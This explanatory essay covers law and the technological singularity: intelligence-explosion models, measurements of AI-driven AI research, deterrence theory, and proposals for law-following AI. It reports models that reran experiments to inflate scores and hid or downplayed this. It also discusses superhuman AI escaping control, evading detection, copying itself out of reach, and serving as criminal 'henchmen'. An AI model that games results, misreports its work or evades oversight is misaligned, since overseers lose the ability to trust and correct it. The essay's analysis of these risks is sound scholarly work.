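# Law and the technological singularity: whether and how law could respond to superhuman AI

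## What the singularity is and where it touches law

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which artificial intelligence (AI) exceeds human ability and change happens too fast for humans to predict or control. The idea began among mathematicians and science-fiction writers. Legal scholars took it up because human law is suited to subjects whom the police can catch, who act slowly enough for courts to respond, and whose misdeeds legislators could roughly have imagined. Sufficiently capable AI might meet none of these conditions. Scholars ask whether law could bind such a system, whether the system should have rights or duties, and whether legislators should act before anyone knows that it will exist.

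In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its lasting name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), describing a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history in the 1950s, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a general audience. Kurzweil based his argument on long exponential trends in computing and expected people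 to merge with their machines.

These writers all gave dates. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil chose 2045. Vinge also cited the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years. This record is a good reason to distrust the dates, but a weaker reason to doubt the mechanism, which depends on its own premises.

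### Three claims under one name

The word mixes three claims, and people often argue for one and suppose that they have established the others.

*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. It could arrive and afterwards improve no faster than cars do. *Accelerating change* could happen without any superhuman mind, through many ordinary inventions that arrive close together. The *limit to prediction* is a claim about human forecasters: past some point their forecasts stop being worth anything. Vinge tied this limit to superintelligence, since people cannot easily foresee what a better mind than theirs will do, but a war can wreck forecasts too. (Lawyers also speak of a "legal singularity", a future in which AI makes law almost fully predictable. That is a different idea, and in one respect nearly the opposite.)

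For law, superintelligence is a problem of enforcement. Courts rely on people who can seize a bank account, lock a door or shut down a machine, and Vinge doubted that anybody could do this to a mind much faster than its keepers. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose masters think a million times more slowly than they do. In the minute a master spends thinking, a prisoner has nearly two years to devise advice that sounds helpful but would also let the prisoner escape. Vinge called this advantage in speed alone "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in quality, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. The distinction matters in court because a patient judge could reconstruct what a merely fast machine had done, but might never follow the reasoning of a better mind.

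Even without a singularity, lawmaking struggles to keep up with accelerating change, because AI becomes a different technology while legislators are still working on a law. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own, measured by the time a person would need. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years to get from proposal to entry into force. Over three years, task length grows about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 500-fold if it doubles every four.

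The limit to prediction matters because much of the law depends on foresight. Legislators who write a safety rule have to describe the danger, and a judge who hears a negligence claim generally asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. If nobody could have foreseen it, the safety rule probably won't cover it, and the victim may go without compensation.

### How an intelligence explosion would run, and where it could stall

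Good's argument has four steps:

1. People build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual task.
2. Designing such machines is an intellectual task, so the machine surpasses people at that too.
3. The machine therefore designs a better machine than people could have designed.
4. The better machine designs a better one still, and each round comes faster, or yields more, than the round before.

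Anyone who accepts the first step has more or less accepted the next two. The last step, Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, needs separate support, because a better designer may not work faster if the next improvement is also harder to find.

A simple growth equation makes the condition exact. Let *I* stand for the capability of the best AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *c*·*I*^*k*, where *c* is a positive constant and *k* measures how strongly present capability feeds back into further gains, after allowing for the growing difficulty of the work. If *k* is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *k* equals 1, the doubling time stays constant. Only if *k* is above 1 does each doubling take less time than the last, and *I* then reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical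 sense. No physical quantity does that, because something its growth depends on runs out first. The practical question is how capable AI has become by then.

The process could stall in several places. AI might never reach the level of a complete researcher. Vinge allowed for this. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, he reasoned, the computers of his day might have fallen short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, hardware progress would level off, and no machine would ever "wake up".

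Even if AI did most of the research, the remaining work could limit how much faster research gets. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up a fraction *p* of a job by a factor *s* speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace, because the thinking and the experiments would take as long as before. In 2026, commenters made a similar point under a post by Thomas Kwa of METR about how much AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One reported testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. Specialists have not settled how much such bottlenecks matter, and Kwa warned that others at METR disagreed with his modelling.

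The remaining limit on the pace of AI progress is compute, the processing power of the chips in data centres. It is the only limit in the most extreme scenario Anthropic has published, according to The Decoder's article on the company's call for a pause option. Compute is of particular interest to lawyers because inspectors can count chips. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic counts compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

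### The evidence on AI-led AI research

Part of the loop is already running, with AI helping to build new AI. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% in March, according to Soni's (2026) Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and ran no part of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on the main internal platform. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world with little step-by-step human direction. The scale for rating Claude's role came from Epoch AI, an independent research group, but Anthropic's own models supplied the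 ratings.

In Epoch AI's own experiment, by contrast, two models fell well short of human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which the models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for the fact that its method slowed training down. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 disclosed the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Epoch AI could not test newer models blind because they had probably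 seen the human paper in their training data, but even they did not fully match the human method.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic measured shares of research work, and much of that work is running the next experiment and fixing what broke. Epoch AI tested whether AI could produce one new idea and carry it through to the end. An AI system could lead a quarter of a company's research and still fail that test. Both measurements have obvious weaknesses. Anthropic evaluated itself, while Epoch AI relied on a single human invention and tested models that others had surpassed before the write-up was ready.

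METR tried to do better by interviewing Anthropic's staff and reviewing internal data. Its researchers estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself accounted for much of the difference, according to *Research group* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Altoona Mirror. But Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The report adds that much of this evidence could be read in several ways anyway. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had warned that outsiders depend almost wholly on what companies volunteer, and may be unable to detect an intelligence explosion, or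 rule one out, in advance.

AI now speeds up AI research considerably, under human supervision, and nobody outside the companies can say whether *k* is above 1. A legislator who wants to wait for proof that an explosion has begun would currently have to get it from the firms she means to regulate.

As of December 2026, the abilities of AI are broad but uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model by itself, from a loosely worded request. Anthropic also compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult junctures, and Claude did at least as well in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best models had gone in six months from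 struggling at a hard strategy video game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The same bulletin covers a trial in which six models attempted eleven of Epoch AI's everyday tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, but could not yet take over the jobs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the skills relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

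### Why a loose word is a legal problem

By the usual definition these systems are not superintelligence, but the White House calls them that. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The White House was still writing "AI" in October (Scribner, *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"*, 2026), and some agencies were still doing so in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

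This matters because lawyers have to apply words to cases. Suppose a legislature forbids anyone to develop "superintelligence" and leaves the word undefined. Judges normally give an undefined word its ordinary meaning. If officials had used the word for chatbots and spam filters for a few years, a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers nearly all modern software. The defence could reply that such a ban would be absurd, so the word must mean something much narrower, but nobody could say what. An insurance policy that excludes losses from "superintelligence" would raise the same difficulty. Drafters can avoid it by defining the word themselves, as the sponsors of actual bills have tried to do. An executive order cannot rewrite a definition that Congress has enacted, such as the definition of "artificial intelligence" that is still in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of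 2020.

### Rights, duties and liability

When one party has a legal right, another usually has a matching duty. If a buyer has a right to delivery, the seller has a duty to deliver, and the buyer can sue if the seller does not. A legal person is an entity that can hold rights or duties in its own name. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems so far are not.

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm or a broken duty. In criminal law the state punishes the wrongdoer, while in civil law the wrongdoer typically compensates the victim. Civil liability often depends on fault, as when a driver fails to take reasonable care. Sometimes it is strict, which means the victim need not prove fault. It can also be vicarious, as when an employer is liable for harm an employee causes on the job. In each case the liable party is a legal person, so when an AI agent causes harm, the victim's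 lawyer has to find a human or a company to hold liable.

Lawmakers can also choose when a rule applies. Ex ante rules apply before harm occurs, as when a regulator tests a drug before anyone may sell it. Ex post rules apply afterwards, when a patient sues or a prosecutor brings charges. Ex post rules cost little to enforce where harm is rare, and they let people experiment, but they depend on a court being able to reach the wrongdoer and on the harm being repairable. Ex ante rules don't depend on either, but they require regulators who know what to look for, so the limit to prediction affects them most.

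### Kolt's three roles for AI agents

Lawyers were applying legal concepts to AI before Vinge's paper appeared. In 1992 Lawrence Solum's "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee or claim constitutional rights. In 2011 Samir Chopra and Laurence White published a book-length legal theory of autonomous artificial agents. Later that decade Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley examined the remedies a court could order against robots, while Frank Pasquale defended "a rule of persons, not machines". After companies began selling AI agents, attention moved to designing AI that follows the law, the subject of a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. By 2026 Barfield and Blitz had published an edited volume, and Simon Chesterman had returned to Solum's question, this time considering superintelligence.

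In *Superintelligence and Law*, Noam Kolt (2026) asks what legal positions AI agents will occupy as they become more capable and autonomous. He leaves open whether superintelligence is feasible or desirable. His example is a start-up whose founder hires no staff and sets three agents to work without oversight. One scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for ideas and builds a prototype, and the third writes forecasts and a pitch for investors.

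The agents in this story are, first, what Kolt calls "de facto" *subjects of law*. They have no legal duties, but their conduct either complies with the law or breaks it. The research agent may have breached the websites' terms of service, the prototype may infringe somebody's patent, and the glowing forecasts may amount to fraud. Kolt notes that California's and New York's statutes on frontier AI already refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

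For the start-up, a defender of ordinary law seems largely right to treat the founder as the legal subject and the agents as tools that cannot themselves be held responsible. This argument weakens as the founder's role shrinks. Vicarious liability developed around employees, who are persons and could themselves have been at fault, and Kolt considers its extension to autonomous software unsettled.

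Agents also become *consumers of law*. The research agent might buy non-public market data under a contract. The prototype agent might negotiate a patent licence and a confidentiality agreement, and if the pitch succeeds, somebody has to sign the investment deal. If the data never arrives, the agent may have reason to sue, but it lacks the legal standing to bring a case. As a workaround, Kolt mentions existing online platforms through which AI agents can hire humans to act for them. Contracts are easier than lawsuits because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all American states have adopted, lets software form a binding contract for the people who use it even if no human reviewed the terms. That works as long as the agent acts for somebody. If the agent has no owner, or nobody can find its owner, the other side has no one to hold to the contract.

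Finally, agents become *producers and enforcers of law*, which Kolt illustrates with examples from government instead of the start-up. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly has similar plans for regulations. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. Kolt's enforcement examples are mostly prospective, such as agents that look for tax evasion or benefit fraud, or that watch street cameras and issue traffic fines.

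None of this requires a singularity, since software well short of superintelligence can break a website's terms or draft a by-law, and some already does. Greater ability changes how much control people keep. For now, the founder can read the forecasts before they go out, and the city council can reject a draft. Kolt expects that agents may eventually decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Police officers and tax inspectors make such choices today, and they answer for them to superiors, courts and, indirectly, voters.

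## Can law bind a subject stronger than its enforcers

A police officer who abuses the power to choose whom to charge can lose her job or her liberty, because superiors and courts are in a position to take them away. Perhaps nobody would be in that position towards a superhuman AI, and several legal scholars have therefore doubted whether human law could bind one. Their doubts amount to an argument like this:

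1. Law binds a subject through sanctions, such as fines, prison or the loss of a licence.
2. A sanction works only if an enforcer can detect the breach, reach the subject and hurt it.
3. Superhuman AI could hide its breaches, stay out of reach and have nothing that an enforcer could usefully take.
4. So law could not bind superhuman AI.

A law can bind people simply by applying to them, as the law against murder still applies to a murderer who has fled abroad. In that sense, a legislature can bind anyone by passing a statute. The sceptic uses "bind" to mean that a law changes what its subject does. Hardly anyone would dispute what a sanction needs in order to work, so the argument depends on whether law works only through sanctions and whether AI would escape them.

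### Law as a threat

The English jurist John Austin gave the sanction theory its classic form in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). For Austin, a law is a command, which means that a sovereign wants something done and is able and willing to inflict an "evil" on anyone who disobeys. To have a legal duty is to be exposed to that evil. This definition almost settles the question in the sceptic's favour, because a sovereign with no means of hurting an AI cannot command it to do anything, even by statute. Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, makes a similar point without relying on Austin. He writes that the legal system can take away a person's property or freedom but cannot prevent a hurricane or make a crow fly west instead of east, and he thinks it cannot directly control AI either.

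In "The Path of the Law" (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised lawyers that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares about the material consequences of his acts but not about ethics. The bad man wants to know what the courts will do to him. If they will do nothing, he has no reason to obey. Most people are not like this, and Holmes did not claim they were, but an AI agent that pursued its goal with no regard for rules would fit the description fairly well.

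### The arithmetic of deterrence

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker worked out the standard account of how much threat it takes to deter an offender. The threat of a sanction deters if *p* × *S* is greater than *g*, where *p* is the probability of suffering the sanction, *S* is the loss it inflicts, and *g* is what the offender gains.

To deter an offence with a gain of 100 and a sanction of 1,000, the probability of detection must exceed 10%. If it is only 1%, the expected penalty is 10, and the offender will go ahead. A legislature can try to make up for poor detection with harsher sanctions, which often cost less than hiring more police. At 1% detection, the sanction would have to exceed 10,000.

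Raising the sanction works only up to a point, because nobody can lose more than they have. If an offender stands to gain 100 and has only 500 to lose, a sanction of 10,000 hurts no more than one of 500, and the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter them. If they have only 50 to lose, even certain detection won't deter them, since 50 is less than the gain. Lawyers call someone with too little to lose "judgment-proof".

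The expected penalty for an AI's breach depends on how likely investigators are to detect it, how likely they are then to catch the AI, and how much the sanction hurts the AI. Suppose investigators detect half of an AI's breaches but catch the AI in only a tenth of those cases. The chance of punishment is then 5%, and a sanction of 1,000 amounts to an expected penalty of 50. Even when a sanction is carried out, it may do little harm. Suppose the AI runs as a hundred identical copies and a court orders the deletion of the one that investigators caught. If the AI's only goal is that the work gets done, it loses about a hundredth of its capacity until another copy is running.

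Detection could also fail because people don't understand what the AI is doing. Kolt quotes a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to maximize profit legally. Schneier expected it to find new ways around the rules, some so far beyond human comprehension that nobody would notice. In the formula, *p* would be close to zero. Some of these tricks might not break any law, so a court couldn't punish them even if it noticed them.

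The formula leaves out a good deal about people. Many would not steal even if the expected penalty were slightly less than the expected gain, because they have consciences, misjudge the odds, and fear prison more than the calculation warrants. A machine that calculated accurately might have none of these traits. A high enough penalty would deter it more reliably than it would deter a person, but the machine would also be more likely to offend if the penalty were slightly too low.

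### Would threats work on AI?

Some lawyers think this cold calculation could allow the law to deter machines. In "'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn" (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor consider a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designers' best efforts. They argue that blaming the agent makes no sense, and that perhaps no human deserves the blame either. But economists have long modelled criminals as weighing costs and benefits, and a machine might fit that model better than any human criminal. A sanction can deter a machine that treats it as a cost, whether or not the machine is capable of guilt. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, in "Remedies for Robots" (2019), likewise found Holmes's bad man a useful guide to machines that weigh costs in code.

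Kolt cites both articles as the more hopeful view and does not share it. Taking a list from Chopra and White's book, he considers what a sanction on an AI agent might be. The authorities could disable or deregister it, bar it from certain activities, confiscate its assets, modify it or destroy it. He sees three obstacles:

- *Developers' reluctance.* The companies that build and use agents may not want to equip them with a vulnerability to sanctions that could cost the companies business. They are bad men too, in Holmes's sense.
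- *Practical impossibility.* If an agent's abilities exceed those of humans, humans may be unable to disable or destroy it.
- *Unknown motives.* Even if people could carry out the threat, it might not deter. The motives of AI agents may differ, in content and in structure, from those of people and companies. For this doubt Kolt cites Lemley and Casey again, so the article he lists among the hopeful ones also supplies some of the difficulties.

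The computer scientist Stuart Russell has expressed the doubt about motives by asking why a robot would care if people imprisoned it for not paying a debt. Gervais uses this question as an epigraph.

Nerantzi and Sartor answer Russell that the robot will care about legal penalties, in the only sense that matters for deterrence, if its designers have made them count as costs in whatever it is trying to maximise. A legislature could order designers to do this, which would also deal with their reluctance. This seems workable for a trading agent with an explicit profit target, a known owner and an account that a regulator can freeze. It helps much less with superhuman AI, because designers would have to know that the penalty had entered the system's goals, and the system would work out that a penalty nobody can impose has an expected cost of zero.

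### Justice among unequals

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never resist or make humans feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought humans should treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own no property. He saw justice as a useful arrangement among beings who can help and trouble one another, so if one side can do neither, the other has no use for it.

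Hume added that Europeans' great superiority over "Indians" had tempted them to imagine themselves in this position and to throw off all restraint. People who believe themselves far stronger than others have generally not treated them gently. Chopra's *Dehumanization As Prerequisite For Moral Failure* opens with Hume's lines.

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart traced law back to equality. He observed that all humans can injure one another and that no individual can dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Mutual restraint therefore benefits everybody. Some people will take its benefits and cheat, so a society needs sanctions, but Hart gave sanctions a more modest role than Austin had. Their purpose is to assure people who are willing to obey that the cheats will not get the better of them. This works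 because those willing to obey are normally stronger, taken together, than the cheats.

Hart then asked what would happen if some people were vastly more powerful than others. Lawbreakers might be stronger than the law's supporters, so trying to punish them could be as dangerous as leaving them alone. The weak would have to live under the protection of the strong on the best terms they could get. He insisted that approximate equality is a fact about humans that could have been otherwise. Vulnerability is another such fact. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind, and Hart wrote that if people were like that, one obvious reason for a rule against killing would vanish.

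Applying these arguments to AI is an inference, since neither Hume nor Hart mentioned machines in these passages, and no work on superintelligence and law appears to draw the conclusion directly from them. It also reverses Hume's example, because humans would be the weaker species. If a superhuman AI had nothing to fear or gain from humans, treating them justly would be no more useful to it than treating Hume's creatures justly was to his humans. An AI that never sleeps and keeps copies of itself in several countries would also lack the weaknesses that, in Hart's account, make restraint worthwhile.

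But Hart was asking whether anyone could dominate without cooperation, so superior intelligence alone does not establish the sceptic's conclusion. An AI that relies on people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken parts depends on their forbearance, however intelligent it is. For Hart's purposes, the important threshold is when AI no longer needs people, which might come well after superintelligence or never.

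The closest published argument draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people need rules of justice when their powers are roughly similar, each is vulnerable to the others, and resources are scarce but not desperately so. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether these conditions would hold between humans and possible future AI systems that had a sense of justice and aims of their own. They treat rough equality as an open question, because even a system of ordinary human ability might copy itself easily and last indefinitely. Such systems would compete with humans for some resources, because data centres need power, but that may not make the two sides depend on each other. AI might be quite capable of fair cooperation and still not need it, and here they recall Aristotle's observation that gods do not need to live in the city.

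Perhaps a legal order can rest on equality even if its members are not in fact equal. In *Dangerous Science*, Risse reads Thomas Hobbes as treating natural equality as something people ought to grant one another for the sake of peace, rather than as a description of them, since the alternative is endless fighting over who is superior. Humans and AI could in principle adopt the same convention. But Hobbes's reason appeals only to those who would suffer from the fighting, and a party confident of winning quickly would not expect to suffer. Hobbes also gave equality a factual basis in *Leviathan*, where he argued that the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Any bargain between humans and AI would likewise depend on what each side could do to or for the other.

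### Neither legal nor illegal

Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the problem is more fundamental than weak enforcement. He thinks autonomous AI is moving beyond the distinction between legal and illegal into "a-legality", a term he takes from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl. An illegal act breaks a rule that applies to it, whereas an a-legal act fits neither category because existing rules do not apply to it.

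Veitch's example starts with companies that copy text and images from the internet to train AI. The companies consider this lawful and the copyright holders consider it theft, but both accept that the question has a legal answer, and a court can decide it. Veitch argues that applying law to what the trained system later does by itself would be futile. No legal person is acting, so concepts such as intention and responsibility do not apply, and the system does not respond to threats.

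Veitch doubts that dictatorships would do better. An authoritarian state can watch its citizens closely and punish them severely, but it cannot frighten software into a confession or rely on its loyalty to the nation. Software can also move or copy itself faster than the police can follow. He points to work by Botao Hu and colleagues on AI agents that run on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain together. Even without being superintelligent, such agents can control their own money and computing resources, and a government that wants to stop one may find no single operator to arrest or machine to unplug.

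This argument combines two claims, and the one about legal categories is weaker. Veitch writes that AI agents can "break the law", which would make little sense if the law did not apply to their conduct. Legislatures can also extend a category when they need to. Under a Nevada statute that Gervais quotes, the automated system of a fully autonomous vehicle counts as performing the physical acts that the law requires of a human driver. A court can find that the car ran a red light even if the system does not understand the traffic code. In the case of the horse, courts have always been able to apply the statute to its owner.

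Veitch's other claim, that nobody can punish these systems, is harder to answer. He is surely right that prison is no punishment for a program. He also says that algorithmic agents do not and will not respond to reasons as humans do, but Nerantzi and Sartor need only a change in behaviour when a penalty enters the calculation. Researchers could test each system for that change, but they could not so easily test whether it would last once the system was strong enough to avoid the penalty.

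### How law governs companies and states

Law already governs subjects far stronger than any individual. A multinational company can have more money and more lawyers than the agency that regulates it, and a government has an army. Yet companies pay fines, and governments comply when they lose in court. Perhaps law could bind a superhuman AI too.

Kolt considers law's record of constraining companies mixed. Veitch describes large technology companies that move easily across borders, pursued by small, underfunded agencies that are each confined to one territory. Still, law constrains companies to some extent, and the reasons it can are fairly clear.

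The most important difference between companies and AI is that companies consist of people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) rejects the comparison between the two because a company's decisions can be traced to human agents and shareholders, while an AI's actions may be opaque even to its makers. Suppose that a chemical company with 50,000 employees hides a toxic leak. The company itself feels no fear, but a prosecutor can frighten a director with the threat of prison, an engineer can refuse to falsify a report, and a clerk can take the documents to a journalist. If 50,000 copies of one AI program did the same work, perhaps none of them would feel fear, shame or resentment.

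Companies also have property that courts can reach. The same is true of AI, at least for now, because it runs on chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and a judge can order the owner to switch them off. This power weakens if the AI can move elsewhere. It also weakens if society comes to depend on the AI, because switching it off would then hurt the people the law is supposed to protect. Veitch compares such systems to the banks that governments rescued in 2008 because they were too big to fail. A judge who is able to have the power cut may not dare to if that would also shut down hospitals and payment systems.

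Rival AIs might also help enforce the law. No company is stronger than all other companies and governments together, and the same might be true of any one AI. The sceptical argument assumes that superhuman AI would face unaided humans. If the police have AI as capable as the suspect's, they are no longer outmatched, and something like Hart's approximate equality returns. This reply holds only if the rival AIs are independent of one another.

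Kolt expects most agents to be built on a few underlying models, so agents that look separate may behave alike. A police AI built on the suspect's model could share the flaw it is meant to catch. People would also need assurance that the police AI itself obeyed the law.

States are a different case because no higher authority has a bigger army. When a government obeys its own supreme court, it does so because enough officials, soldiers and voters would refuse to go along with defiance. Hart argued more generally that no government can coerce anyone unless enough people cooperate with it voluntarily. Many of those people treat the law as a reason to act and not merely as a warning, which is evidence against the premise that law binds only through sanctions. Whether engineers could build an AI that treats law the same way is a separate question. If an AI did not, and needed no human staff who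 did, the example of states would give no reason to think law could bind it.

Relations between states are closer to the situation the sceptic fears. Hart wrote that for centuries states differed so much in strength that organised sanctions were impossible, and law was confined to matters that did not affect their "vital" interests. Even so, states kept many of their agreements. A powerful AI might similarly follow the rules on contracts and traffic, which would barely hinder it, but ignore a rule that would keep it from getting something important. Such law is worth having, but it would fail in the cases that worry people most.

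### Binding the developers instead

Many lawyers would give the sceptic a simpler answer, which is to bind the people who make and use the AI. Gervais builds his whole proposal on this answer. He argues that because law works on human minds, legislators should require programmers, owners and users to put ethical rules into their machines, along with kill switches, which he considers necessary but far from sufficient. The deterrence calculation then applies to people and companies, whom the state can locate, fine or imprison. This is a strong answer for the AI of 2026, because most of the conduct that Veitch calls a-legal has a company behind it that a court can find.

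Law becomes less able to bind AI as AI becomes more autonomous. Gervais distinguishes harm that people intended or caused through a programming mistake from harm that occurs when people choose the goal and the machine chooses a destructive way to reach it. In the second case, the machine's decision may break the chain of causation between the developer and the victim, and a court may be unable to hold the developer liable fairly. Legislators can partly close this gap by making developers strictly liable.

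Strict liability does not remove the ceiling on sanctions. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to release a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. If a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk, society would want the company to buy it, but a company that considered only its liability would not buy it. Directors who feared prison might decide differently. But a developer who is anonymous, or whose country will not cooperate, may fear neither prison nor damages.

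Law cannot control an AI system through its developers once they can no longer control it themselves. Chesterman notes that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on the state being able to compel obedience, and he says a kill switch is reassuring only while machines remain fallible. A court can order a director to shut a system down and jail her for contempt if she refuses. If she is willing but unable, neither jailing her nor awarding damages would stop the system, though damages might compensate some victims and her example might make other developers more careful.

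## AI built to obey the law without being threatened

Several legal scholars propose that developers build AI to obey the law, so that the law could affect a superhuman AI's conduct even if nobody could punish it or switch it off. They reject the sceptic's premise that law binds only through sanctions, and take their alternative from Hart.

### The internal point of view

Holmes's bad man looks at law from the outside, as a forecast of what the courts will do to him. Hart thought this left out how most people use rules. A person who takes what he called the "internal point of view" treats a rule as a reason to act and as a standard for criticising anyone who breaks it. In one of his examples, an observer who merely recorded traffic would learn that cars usually stop at a red light, but not that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop. A driver can treat it this way without approving of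 the rule. She may think the light is in the wrong place and still stop when there are no police nearby.

In the deterrence formula, the bad man obeys only if *p* × *S* is greater than *g*. The driver never makes that comparison, so she obeys even when *p* is zero. An AI with the same disposition would obey even if it could outwit every investigator.

Hart was describing people, and scholars dispute whether a machine could accept a rule in his sense. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) avoid this dispute by arguing that developers can design an AI agent to act like someone who regards the law as binding, whatever its mental states. That would be enough for most purposes, but a bad man who expects the police to catch him acts the same way. He behaves differently from someone who regards the law as binding only when they expect to get away with a crime, so a developer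 who sees a closely supervised AI obey the law can't tell which one it resembles.

### Loyal agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast two kinds of loyal AI agent. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever it expects its user to gain by it, while a "law-following AI" refuses illegal orders. In one of their scenarios, a team of agents called Cyber SEAL Team Six kills a politician by hacking his self-driving campaign bus and steering it off a bridge. The agents imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey such an order, and some probably would, but AI henchmen would have no reason to disobey.

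The authors therefore think their case is strongest for AI that exercises government power. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that obstacle. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want officials to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them such power.

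Corporate law offers a precedent for building obedience into an artificial actor. Under Delaware law, founders can set up a company only for lawful purposes. Directors who knowingly make it break the law breach their duties, and a court can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues read these rules as a kind of design requirement that legislators could extend to AI agents.

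They don't want agents to obey every law. They care far more about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law than about jaywalking, and they would let an agent take some legal risk where the law is uncertain. A sceptical reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier online post by O'Keefe, objected that an AI needs no special training to obey a good enough law, because an AI that followed human preferences would obey it anyway. That is true only if the AI follows the right preferences, since one that does exactly what its user wants will help a criminal user break the law.

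Developers could instead train AI to follow good values, but at present a few companies choose those values. In 2024 Google tried to make its Gemini image generator produce more diverse pictures, and the generator drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. Critics took this as evidence that employees were building their politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the laws of a democracy are a more legitimate constraint on AI than any company's values, because elected representatives passed them and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

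*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the broader field of legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. An AI could obey legal rules and use lawyers' methods to interpret unclear instructions. Its designers could also borrow legal structures, such as an agent's duty to stay within its authority and ask when in doubt. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound" for safe conduct. An AI that obeyed every law could still treat people badly, because much unkind and dangerous behaviour is lawful.

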